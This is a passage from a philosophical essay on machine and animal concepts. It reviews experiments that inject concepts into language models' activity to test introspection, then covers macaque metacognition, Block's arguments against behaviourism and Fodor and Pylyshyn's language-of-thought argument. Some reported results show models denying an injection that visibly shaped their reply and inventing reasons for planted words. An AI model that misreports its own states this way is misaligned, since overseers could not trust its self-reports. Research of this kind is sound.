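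The models still usually failed to detect the injected concept. Sometimes a model denied noticing an injection that had plainly affected its reply. With "ocean" injected, one model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey left out the explanation and just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

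Lindsey also checked whether injections make a model more likely to say yes to any question. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also have reported a detection because doing so led to talking about the injected concept, such as bread. He therefore told it that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18 per cent of trials.

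Another experiment comes closer to testing how a model judges its own answers. Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to give the word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in the reply himself, for instance with "bread" after an unrelated sentence. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident. If he had injected the activity pattern for "bread" into the model on the earlier sentence, it called the word an accident less often and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the pattern for an unrelated word had less effect, and injecting the "bread" pattern only after the reply did not have a similar effect. The conversation up to the model's judgment was the same in every case, so that judgment depended on something that was not in the text.

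### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: this influence runs inside the model, and not through text the model has already written.
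4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its state internally, and does not just turn the state into words.

Lindsey's second criterion, grounding, requires a model's self-report to depend causally on the inner state it describes. A model that correctly describes itself as a neural network fails this criterion if it is only repeating what it learned in training. In the self-correction condition, "grounding" instead means whatever makes a state be about something, such as trees. A report can depend causally on an inner state even if that state is not about anything in the world.

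The third criterion excludes rereading by definition. This is reasonable for defining introspection, but it doesn't show that rereading is useless as a check. The fourth criterion is the hardest to establish. If researchers stimulate a model's pattern for "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that has become the most likely next word. Asking whether there is an unexpected thought avoids this problem, because the pattern for "love" does not directly make "yes" more likely. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found the metacognitive representation itself.

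### Is it only detecting that something is odd?

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order computation. A model has privileged access if its report depends on its internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. Its computation is second-order if it represents something about its own representations.

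Some apparent successes fail the first requirement. Ji-An and colleagues computed labels from a model's internal activity as it read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They then gave the model labelled examples and had it label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words' representations before any processing in context, and these did at least as well as the model. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had models predict how strongly their activity favoured a fact, such as that the capital of France is Paris, over a false claim in the prompt that it is Rome. On one measure, Gemma 3 27B was right 48 per cent of the time, while a classifier that saw only the equivalent of "France" and "Rome" was right 57 per cent.

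Concept injection meets the first requirement, since the input stays the same. Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activity" and "my current state is unusual" are always true together. They separated the two by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of results, often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers added "altered text" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell altered text from altered activity. Llama tended to answer that someone had altered its activity, and Qwen that nothing had happened.

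This is strong evidence that these models do not know where an unusual state comes from, but weaker evidence that they do not monitor their states. A person can notice a tune in their head without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues accept this, and add that passing the test would not have proved monitoring either, because a simple rule that reports tampering whenever activity becomes too strong might also pass.

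*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found a related weakness in two very large open models. Qwen3 235B claimed to detect an injection on up to 54 per cent of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept on at most 14 per cent. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" three times out of four. Its wrong guesses were not related to the injected concept, as would be expected if it had partial access to the content. Injection also led it to make other strange claims. On 29 per cent of trials at one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands, though it claimed to detect an injected thought more often.

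The same study contains good evidence that the models were not just reading their own text. Lederman and Mahowald put an out-of-place word such as "Bread" into the visible text of the model's earlier reply. When they did this without an injection, neither model ever claimed to detect one. The researchers compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's influential account of human introspection, on which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was. If that account is right, people would often fail to meet a standard that required accurate reports of content.

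One experiment did find that a model could partly identify an injected concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it, so only the stored activity could carry any trace. The probability of "yes" after an injection was 0.3 per cent, but it rose to 39.9 per cent when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states. With the same document but no injection, it was 0.8 per cent. When the researchers listed nine concepts and read the model's choice from a late internal layer, the choice carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which one they had injected, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald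 reply that an injected concept may make its own name more likely without the model recognising that anyone injected it.

### Seen or only thought?

Allen proposed that a representation is intentional if the system that uses it can distinguish the representation's content from reality. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested something close to this in six models that process images. Each model was shown a picture, sometimes with a concept injected, and had to state what it saw, whether a thought had been injected, and what that thought was.

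When shown a plain grey image, Gemma 3 27B named the injected concept as a thought, rather than something it saw, on 35 per cent of trials. It reported an injection on three of 972 trials without one. When the researchers made the same injections but asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind, it named the concept about 3 per cent of the time, so asking about thoughts raised the rate. None of the other models clearly showed this increase.

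But Gemma's success rate fell from 35 per cent to 3 when the picture contained an unrelated object. Stronger injections made it more likely to report that the concept was visible, which it did up to 51 per cent of the time with the grey image. After an injection into the activity that represents the picture, Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. With a differently worded prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93 per cent of pictures, often one suggested by the object, such as "temptation" for an apple. Allen's vervets, by comparison, spent time inspecting the mirror that had misled them. Gemma showed a limited ability to separate thoughts from sights, but lost it when there was something to see, which is when it would be most useful.

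### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Another approach compares a model's predictions about itself with other models' predictions about it, without altering the model's activity. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests for this called Introspect-Bench. In one test, a model predicts a particular word, such as the fifth, of the reply it would give to a prompt, without writing the reply. In another, it predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. It also has to identify which of five similar questions led to one of its answers, and to guess a secret word from clues that another copy of itself wrote.

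The models predicted their own words correctly between 38 and 60 per cent of the time. Across the tests, they tended to predict themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This is some evidence of privileged access, but it may not involve monitoring. A model that has to predict its fifth word can begin to compute the reply and read off the result, as someone might find out what they would say by starting to say it. Singh and colleagues make this point about an earlier study of self-prediction by Binder and colleagues. Lindsey also cites an argument by Song and colleagues that a model predicts similar models best, and is most similar to itself.

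Naphade and colleagues found that when Qwen3 32B predicted its eventual choice in an ethical dilemma, it spread its attention over more of the text than when it answered at once. Copying this wider spread into the immediate answer produced about 24 per cent of the shift between that answer and the prediction. This proposed mechanism also fits a simpler reading, that the model was thinking harder about the dilemma, which is how Byrne would expect someone to find out what they will decide. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. It cites a result in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, than at predicting other models'.

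A stronger case comes from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, who gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had five hidden weights, and the right choice was the option with the higher value:

value of an option = sum over attributes of: weight × position of the attribute in its range, from 0 to 1

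Suppose only two attributes matter, with a weight of −100 for noise and 50 for capacity. A machine at 0.2 for noise and 0.4 for capacity is worth −20 + 20, or 0. One at 0.6 and 0.8 is worth −60 + 40, or −20, so the model should choose the first. The weights were not included in the training, which contained only choices.

The researchers asked the model to state the weights in separate conversations, where it could not see its earlier choices. Early in training, its choices already followed the hidden weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it stated correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

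Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 models that reported their preferences accurately with 32 that did not. For each model, they estimated how much each part of a small trained addition contributed to its choices and to its reports. The similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means an identical pattern. So the accurate models' reports relied partly on the same parts of the addition as their choices. But the two groups overlapped, so the measure can't reliably identify which individual models report accurately. The preferences were also much simpler than most of what a model might have to report.

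### How the reports come about

Evidence about mechanisms can also help answer the anomaly-detection objection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues, traces a mechanism for detecting injections in Gemma 3 27B. "Gate" features in the model's later layers promote the answer "no" and are usually most active when there is no injection. Very many weaker features in earlier layers respond to injected patterns and suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the leading gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Doing the same to the features that most promoted "yes" made no meaningful difference, which counts against the explanation that injections merely push the model towards agreement.

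The mechanism appears to develop late in training. Before developers trained Gemma to behave as an assistant, it produced reports of detecting a thought on about 40 per cent of trials, whether there was one or not. In another model, OLMo, reliable detection first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the task harder to pass by guessing. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". Someone who saw only the text would have at most a one in ten chance of finding the position.

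They then looked for the responsible attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. A group of 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model reported a position at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named. In a crossed test, the researchers gave the gate heads the activity from an injection at one position and the router heads the activity from an injection at another.

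| Model | Found the injected position | Answered "none" when there was no injection | Crossed test: named the router heads' position | Crossed test: named the gate heads' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% | 38% | 3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% | 38% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 40% | 5% |

The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts whose positions the models had found most easily. Still, accuracy was below chance with random patterns of the same size, so the models were not responding to the size of the disturbance alone.

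Identifying which sentence was disturbed may not require much self-knowledge, however. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a probe to tell which of nine sentences they had disturbed. In a network with random, untrained weights, the probe was right 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing. The disturbance leaves a trace that spreads through the network even without training, and a trained model may only have to learn to detect it.

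Zou and colleagues reply to the objection by arguing that anomaly detection can count as introspection. On Lindsey's criteria, they argue, a model that detects a change in its own activity is introspecting, provided its report depends on that change internally and does not just translate it into words. This is a fair use of the word, but introspection in this sense is a smaller achievement than judging whether an answer is right.

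### What would show that a model monitors its own states?

Two comparisons would help distinguish monitoring from anomaly detection. The first compares the model's reports about its states with those of an outside reader, who sees all the text but none of the inner activity. According to Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers have rarely used an independent observer of a model's visible output, and the one clear case concerned sampling temperature. The second compares the model's reports on states that are equally unusual but differ in content. These reports should vary with the content if the model is monitoring its states, but not if it is only detecting that something is unusual.

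Detecting an injected concept passes the first comparison because the prompt stays the same. It does less well on the second, because the gates in Gemma respond in much the same way to many different patterns, and when Qwen guessed wrong, it mostly guessed "apple". The router heads do carry specific information, but it is about where a disturbance occurred.

Lindsey's experiment with the planted replies holds up better in both comparisons. Injecting "bread" makes the model's activity more unusual, so if the model were only detecting that something was unusual, it should have become more likely to report that something had gone wrong. Instead it became more likely to accept "bread" as its own word, and this effect depended on the match between the injected pattern and the word. The model may still not have consulted anything like an intention. The injection could have changed how it represented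 the earlier sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural response when it worked out again what it would have said. The model could usually still copy out the sentence correctly, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

The evidence from trained preferences also holds up, since nothing unusual happens in the model when it reports them. But the model is reporting a lasting tendency stored in its weights. It could know about that tendency without noticing its current state, just as a forester may know that they tend to confuse hornbeams with beeches without noticing that they are doing so now.

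Noticing a mistake about conkers requires a different mechanism, because a model that confidently writes "sweet chestnut" may be processing the question normally, and an anomaly detector would then find nothing. To test for a monitor that draws on inner states, researchers could leave that answer in place, add the pattern for "horse chestnut" to the activity stored from writing it, and ask the model whether the answer is right. They could then repeat the test with a question to which "sweet chestnut" is the correct answer. If the model withdrew only the wrong answer, and an equally strong pattern for "bread" made no difference, its judgement would depend on what its inner states represented about the tree. If it withdrew both answers, the pattern would only have pushed it towards a different word.

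## Is the right behaviour enough?

An experiment that changes a model's inner activity but leaves its text unchanged is worth doing only if it matters how the model comes to withdraw an answer. Behaviourists about concepts think it doesn't matter, because they hold that to have the concept of a tree is to respond suitably to trees and to other things, including things the system has never encountered.

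Suppose engineers build two networks that classify every possible photograph in the same way and retract the same answers at the same moments, but only one contains an integrated monitor. No external test could distinguish them, and people who used them would have no reason to care which was which. We already judge one another by behaviour. A teacher who wants to know whether a child has the concept of a tree shows the child a birch, a sunflower and a lamp post, and does not examine the child's brain. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held the same view about language. If a robot behaved in all the ways that are essential to a speaker, Dummett would credit it with knowing what its words mean, however different its internal workings were from ours.

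### How well pigeons sort trees

The pigeon experiment that prompted Allen and Hauser's doubts shows how much sorting alone can achieve. For *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) used 1,840 colour slides from all four seasons in New England, half of which showed a tree or part of one. Four hungry pigeons saw 80 slides a day, for about 30 seconds each. When a slide showed a tree, pecking a key brought food every so often. When it didn't, pecking brought no food, and the slide stayed on for at least ten seconds after each peck.

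After about 75 sessions, the researchers ran ten in which every slide was new. They scored each pigeon by comparing how fast it pecked at different slides:

score = pairs in which the tree slide drew faster pecking / all pairs of one tree slide and one other slide

The pigeons saw 40 slides with trees and 40 without, and each pigeon's score was the fraction of the 1,600 possible pairs in which it pecked faster at the tree. Random pecking would score about 0.5. The typical score was about 0.9 for three of the pigeons and 0.745 for the fourth. Other pigeons averaged 0.79, both at picking out water, from the Atlantic to small puddles, and at picking out a particular woman they had never seen in person. When the researchers chose slides they found hard themselves, nine of the 11 pigeons scored roughly at chance, which suggests that the birds' categories were at least similar to ours.

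The trees had no single feature in common, so Herrnstein and colleagues found it easier to describe the pigeons' behaviour by what the slides showed than by the patterns of light on the screen. They concluded that each experiment had "demonstrated a concept". This is a very good illustration of the behaviourist view that the right behaviour is enough, although the researchers also thought that inborn tendencies must help a pigeon settle on one of the many categories that would fit the same slides.

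Later research has given less reason to credit pigeons with concepts. According to Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013), pigeons probably reduce complicated pictures to a few visual features. A behaviourist can accept this, because a pigeon that relies on a few features will missort pictures when trees lack those features or other things have them, and these mistakes count against its having the concept of a tree. But a behaviourist must deny that a pigeon could sort every possible picture correctly and still lack the concept.

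### Concepts as abilities

Simple behaviourism has difficulty with subjects that are unwilling or unable to respond. A pigeon that has just eaten won't peck, and a forester who is joking may call an oak a lamp post. What they do depends on what else they want and believe, an objection Block credits to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Behaviourists can appeal to capacities, meaning what the pigeon could do if it were hungry or the forester if they were serious. Block points out that this brings inner states into the definition, though a behaviourist may describe those states in physiological terms.

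Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) gives capacities a central place and compares mental words to "brittle". To call a glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, not to name a hidden event that makes it break. Block quotes Ryle as saying that when we judge whether someone has acted intelligently, we are asking about "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents" rather than causes. But Ryle distinguished skills from mere habits. A habit produces much the same performance each time, while a skilled person adapts to the circumstances and is ready to notice and correct mistakes.

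On this milder view, the concept of a tree is a many-sided ability. Someone who has it can pick out trees, say what follows from something being a tree, plant one, and withdraw the word after misusing it. Räz gives a similar account of concepts. An ability theorist can therefore agree with Allen that catching one's own mistakes counts towards having a concept, and can deny that Herrnstein's pigeons showed enough to count as having one. The ability theorist objects only to the self-correction condition's reference to parts. Ryle treats readiness to correct oneself as a property of the person, just as brittleness is a property of the glass, and attributing it to someone does not describe a mechanism.

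The comparison with glass helps Ryle less than it seems to. A glass is brittle because of how its atoms hold together, and a manufacturer who understands this can make tougher glass. We can describe an ability and also look for its basis. This doesn't settle whether two systems could have the same abilities while only one of them had the concept.

### Animals that skip hard questions

A behaviourist can also argue that self-monitoring is only learned behaviour. An animal that seems to doubt its own answer may just have learned which situations tend to end badly. Psychologists have argued for years about whether this explains the results of experiments that let an animal decline a difficult trial.

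*Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) describes one such experiment. On each trial, a macaque saw a box of lit dots at one of 60 densities and had to answer "sparse" for the lower 30 or "dense" for the upper 30. It got food for a right answer and a pause with no trials for a wrong one. It could also skip to the next trial, with neither food nor pause. Over about 3,000 trials, the macaque skipped most often near the border between levels 30 and 31, where the task was hardest. People often show the same pattern, and they say they skip when they feel unsure.

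The associative explanation uses only the history of rewards and doesn't require the macaque to register that it is unsure. Whenever answering "sparse" at some density leads to a pause, the macaque's tendency to give that answer at that density weakens. Skipping always has the same result, so the tendency to skip stays equally strong at every density. The macaque makes whichever response is strongest. If "sparse" has a strength of 0.9 at level 5 and 0.05 at level 29, and skipping has a strength of 0.1 at both, the macaque will answer at level 5 and skip at level 29.

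Smith and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the macaque's choices, and its predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average. They also fitted a model in which the macaque monitors its uncertainty and skips whenever the density seems to lie between 27.1 and 34.2. That model was off by 1.4 points. They drew no conclusion from the difference, because either model, with its settings adjusted, can reproduce the other's predictions almost exactly. A good fit therefore supports neither explanation. Experimenters have looked for a difference between the two explanations by changing the situation, though some behaviourists might say there was never one to find.

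One approach is to withhold the information an animal needs to learn associations. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty monitoring*, Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) gave no feedback until the end of each block of trials, so the animals could not connect a reward or a pause with a particular picture. One of two monkeys still skipped the difficult trials, as did the human participants. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) also delayed the feedback and moved their monkeys through a series of quite different tasks, so that cues the monkeys had learned to avoid in one task helped little in the next. The monkeys still skipped the hardest trials. In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, Le Pelley (2012) responded that simple reinforcement learning can explain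 even this.

Other experiments test memory, so nothing on the screen has to show which trials are hard. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox, describes how Hampton let macaques decline a test of which picture they had seen earlier, in return for a food they liked less. They declined more tests after long delays, when their memories were worse. But when they had the choice, they still performed well on the tests they took after long delays, which is harder to explain if they had simply learned to avoid long delays. If a macaque remembers the picture half the time after the longest delay, and otherwise guesses among four, it will be right 62.5 per cent of the time. If it declined tests only because the delay was long, it would take fewer of them but still get 62.5 per cent of those right. To do better, it has to accept tests more often when it remembers the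 picture.

Smith and colleagues also report that giving macaques a second task at the same time disrupted their skipping far more than their "sparse" and "dense" answers. That is difficult to explain if all three are the same kind of learned reaction to what is on the screen. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, conclude that researchers now agree that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes, while the evidence on capuchin monkeys remains unclear. They also describe a subtler doubt from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. A hard trial may make a monkey anxious, and the monkey may act on its anxiety without representing that it doesn't know the answer.

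Those who favour associative explanations often appeal to Morgan's Canon, the rule that we should not explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* notes that psychologists rarely apply the rule to people. Smith and colleagues add that when monkeys and people produce nearly the same graph, explaining the two graphs in different ways is hardly simpler. We depend less on such rules with an artificial network, because researchers can look inside it.

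A learned response can still be monitoring. Children often learn to check their sums to get marks, but they are still checking them. The response is monitoring if it depends on the state of the animal's own memory and not just on how the picture looks. The experiments on memory and on the second task are fairly good evidence that some macaques' responses depend on more than the picture.

A macaque can monitor its uncertainty without meeting the self-correction condition. Skipping a trial requires only first-order confidence, and a macaque that skips has given no answer to reject. Betting on an answer it has already given comes closer to meeting the condition. Kornell, Son and Terrace showed monkeys six pictures and then nine, only one of which had been among the six. After touching one of the nine, the monkeys chose a symbol for high or low confidence, and chose "high" more often when they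 were right. But a weak memory would also lead to a low bet, even if the monkey never judged its answer wrong.

### A machine with a reply to everything

Allen agrees that behaviour is our evidence, but when an animal catches its own errors, he infers that it has an internal standard. A strict behaviourist won't make this inference and asks what the standard adds to the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Block answers by describing a machine that behaves the right way but has nothing worth calling intelligence.

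Block begins by giving behaviourism the best definition of intelligence he can find. One convincing conversation can't be enough, because Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA fooled people in the 1960s by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock replies. So Block defines the behaviourist's "conversational intelligence" as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including those nobody happens to make.

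Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might use those his Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores the list. When someone types a first sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they drew up the list.

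The same machine would pass a behavioural test of self-correction. In some of the stored conversations, Aunt Bertha would call a giant hogweed a tree, remember that its stem is soft, and take the word back. But the machine would produce the correction in the same way as the mistake, by looking up the next line, without checking its answer against anything.

We already accept that how a performance comes about can show that it was misleading, which is Block's answer to the complaint that he has simply given "intelligent" a new meaning. His example is Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn his method, we stop admiring his chess. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues against Block that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. Defending that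 view would require finding a fault in what the machine can say, which is difficult if the programmers have foreseen every remark. They might fail to foresee this morning's news, but an intelligent person, such as Robinson Crusoe, can also be unaware of the news.

### Could anyone build it?

Nobody could build Block's machine as he first describes it. If there are only 1,000 words to choose from, the number of strings of 20 words is:

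1,000²⁰ = (10³)²⁰ = 10⁶⁰

Most of these strings are gibberish, but a computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked only about 4 × 10²⁶. Block estimates that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

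The programmers could save space by storing just one reply to each remark, so that the conversations branch only when the other person speaks. With 50 remarks from that person, there would still be (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, branches.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. A definition says what something is in every possible case, so a single imaginary exception refutes it. This seems to answer anyone who thinks that having a concept simply is behaving in certain ways. It is much weaker against the claim that the right behaviour is enough to settle the matter for any system we could ever meet. If no list could be long enough, a system that copes with a wide enough variety of new remarks must be doing something other than looking them up.

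Dennett proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an explosion in the number of cases to search. Block objects that this definition places a condition on what happens inside the system, which behaviourists wanted to do without. He adds that human thinking may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful, in which case people would count as unintelligent under a strict version of Dennett's condition.

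The rejoinder about size therefore supports Allen more than the strict behaviourist. It explains why varied behaviour is such good evidence of inner organisation, but it doesn't show that the organisation includes a monitor. The tree network, for example, takes photographs of 1,024 pixels. Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible photographs, and the network has an answer for each of them with only 20,500 weights. It is not a list of stored answers, yet no part of it checks whether its answers are right.

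### What a behaviourist can accept

Judging and correcting should pose no problem for a behaviourist, since both show in a system's behaviour. Researchers can count how many wrong answers a system withdraws, and how many right ones, when nobody has hinted at a mistake. They can then check whether it does better on new cases. A single withdrawal may be ambiguous. In a later essay, Block remarks that the same movements could be throwing or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause. A language model's withdrawal might be a correction or just agreement with a user who sounded doubtful. Observing more of the model's behaviour will usually show which it was, because a model that only goes along with the user will give up right answers as readily as wrong ones.

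The integration condition is harder to accept. Suppose one sealed box contains the tree network and a separate checker, which replaces any label it judges wrong before the label leaves the box. A second box contains a single network with an integrated monitor. If both boxes always produce the same labels, a behaviourist has to treat them alike. A defender of the condition will object that the network in the first box still takes the lamp post for a tree. The behaviourist can reply that the concept belongs to the whole box, much as Clark credits the whole creature with knowledge. Block's machine gives us a reason to look inside the boxes, but it doesn't show that a network with a separate checker is organised in the wrong way. Showing this would require a further argument about what makes a judgement the system's own. Grounding raises a similar difficulty if it depends on history, since two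 systems with different histories could behave alike.

A behaviourist has a stronger case against requiring separate subnetworks. Block imagines Martians who behave as we do although their minds process information quite differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His argument excludes at least one kind of inner process without requiring any particular one. By the same reasoning, if a network judges its answers with the same units that produced them, we shouldn't deny that it has a concept just because an engineer can't identify a separate monitor.

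Monkeys may well have a mechanism for judging confidence that is partly separate from the one they use to perform a task. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports an experiment that used magnetic pulses to interfere with the brains of macaques. It found that one area of the prefrontal cortex supports their judgements of confidence independently of how well they perform the task. This does not show that a neural network would need the same separation.

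## Does having a concept require sentence-like structure inside?

Behaviourists object that the self-correction condition requires more inner organisation than a concept needs. But defenders of the language of thought object that a network could have a grounded, integrated monitor and still have nothing inside that works like a word. On their view, a system without inner words has no concepts to correct.

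The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out two requirements for the internal symbols of a language of thought. The symbols need a combinatorial syntax, a set of rules for building larger symbols out of smaller ones. They also need a compositional semantics, so that the meaning of a larger symbol depends on the meanings and arrangement of its parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argues that human thought meets both requirements and that connectionist networks, as their builders usually describe them, do not.

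### From "John loves Mary" to inner symbols

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement.
3. The states of a connectionist network cause one another, but no state is a part of another.
4. So a network either fails to explain why thought is systematic, or explains it only by implementing a system of symbols, as a computer's circuits implement a program.

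Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first premise by comparing a native speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Native speakers can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", so systematicity concerns how words combine, not how many words someone knows. Thought must be systematic too, because understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses.

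An older argument starts from productivity, the capacity to understand an unlimited number of sentences, such as those containing ever longer versions of "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". Connectionists could reply that a finite brain has no unlimited capacities. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore base their argument on systematicity, which can be demonstrated with short sentences alone.

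The second premise is easiest to see with grammar. If "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, and "loves" can stand between any two noun phrases, then someone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John" and even "John loves John". If each sentence were a single sign with no parts, understanding one wouldn't help with understanding another, just as understanding "rabbit" doesn't help with understanding "tree".

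For the third premise, they compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes symbols on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P, however long P and Q are. The expression "A and B" on its tape literally contains "A". The second machine is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". Only the label on the first node has parts, and the network would run exactly as before if someone swapped the labels. Spreading each node over many units would not help. A pattern across 20 hidden units has parts in one sense, but they could not be rearranged into another thought.

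Extending this argument to concepts requires one more premise. Fodor supplied it in a later book, where he claimed that concepts are constituents of thoughts. If he is right, a network whose states have no recurring parts has no concepts, however well it sorts its inputs.

### A monitor without words

Even if the tree network has a grounded, integrated monitor and so meets the self-correction condition, it may still be unable to represent that the lamp post is taller than the tree, or that the tree is hiding the lamp post. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, the monitor is just another node with a connection that can suppress the "tree" node. Adding such connections never makes one state part of another, so if their argument succeeds, self-correction alone cannot give a network concepts.

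This rules out only the idea that self-correction is enough for a network to have concepts. Self-correction could still be necessary. Having inner symbols also doesn't guarantee self-correction. A machine with a tape could write "that is a tree" about a lamp post, infer "that is a plant" by a good rule, and never check either sentence against anything.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers objects that the argument proves too much. If being a network were enough to rule out systematic thought, then a network that implemented a symbol system would lack systematic thought too, and so would the brain. But Fodor and Pylyshyn say that networks can implement symbol systems, so the objection works only against a careless version of their third premise. Kenneth Aizawa and others raised a better objection, that a symbol system could have a rule allowing "John" only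 before "loves" and "Mary" only after it. Its thoughts would have parts, and its rules would respond to them, but it could not think that Mary loves John. Having parts therefore makes systematic thought possible without guaranteeing it, so a defender of inner symbols must also make some claim about which rules minds use.

### Recombining without sentences

Evans's generality constraint leads to a similar requirement. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat it as a discovery about minds that anyone who can think certain thoughts can also think related ones, whereas Evans treats this as part of what having a thought means. Someone who can think that Anji is tall, and who has the concept of being rich, must be able to think that Anji is rich. If they could not, we should conclude that they never had a concept of Anji, only some response that resembled one. Evans preferred to describe the structure of thought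 in terms of abilities. Thinking that Anji loves Bryce exercises an ability also used in thinking that Anji is tall. This does not require a separate symbol for Anji anywhere in the brain, so a connectionist can accept the constraint without accepting a language of thought.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues that concepts are abilities that a thinker can recombine for itself, independently of what it is perceiving at the time, so recombination alone is not enough. A bee's dance involves recombination, since it can pair many directions with many distances, but a bee normally dances about food it has just visited. A person can think about a distant meadow at midnight because they are planning a picnic. The tree network does nothing unless someone gives it a photograph. A language model needs some text to start it, but the text need not mention trees. If someone asks the model to plan a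 quiet garden, it may consider a hornbeam hedge and reject it as too slow to grow.

Camp has also argued that maps can be systematic. A map that can show the oak north of the pond can show the pond north of the oak, because the same marks can go in different places. A diagram with an arrow from J to M could show that John loves Mary, and reversing the arrow would show that Mary loves John. Neither the map nor the diagram has a subject or a verb. The second premise of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument therefore supports only a need for recurring parts that can change places, which is a weaker requirement than a language. Sentences have other advantages, such as expressing "not", "if" and "every", which maps do badly.

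### Two thoughts as two patterns of numbers

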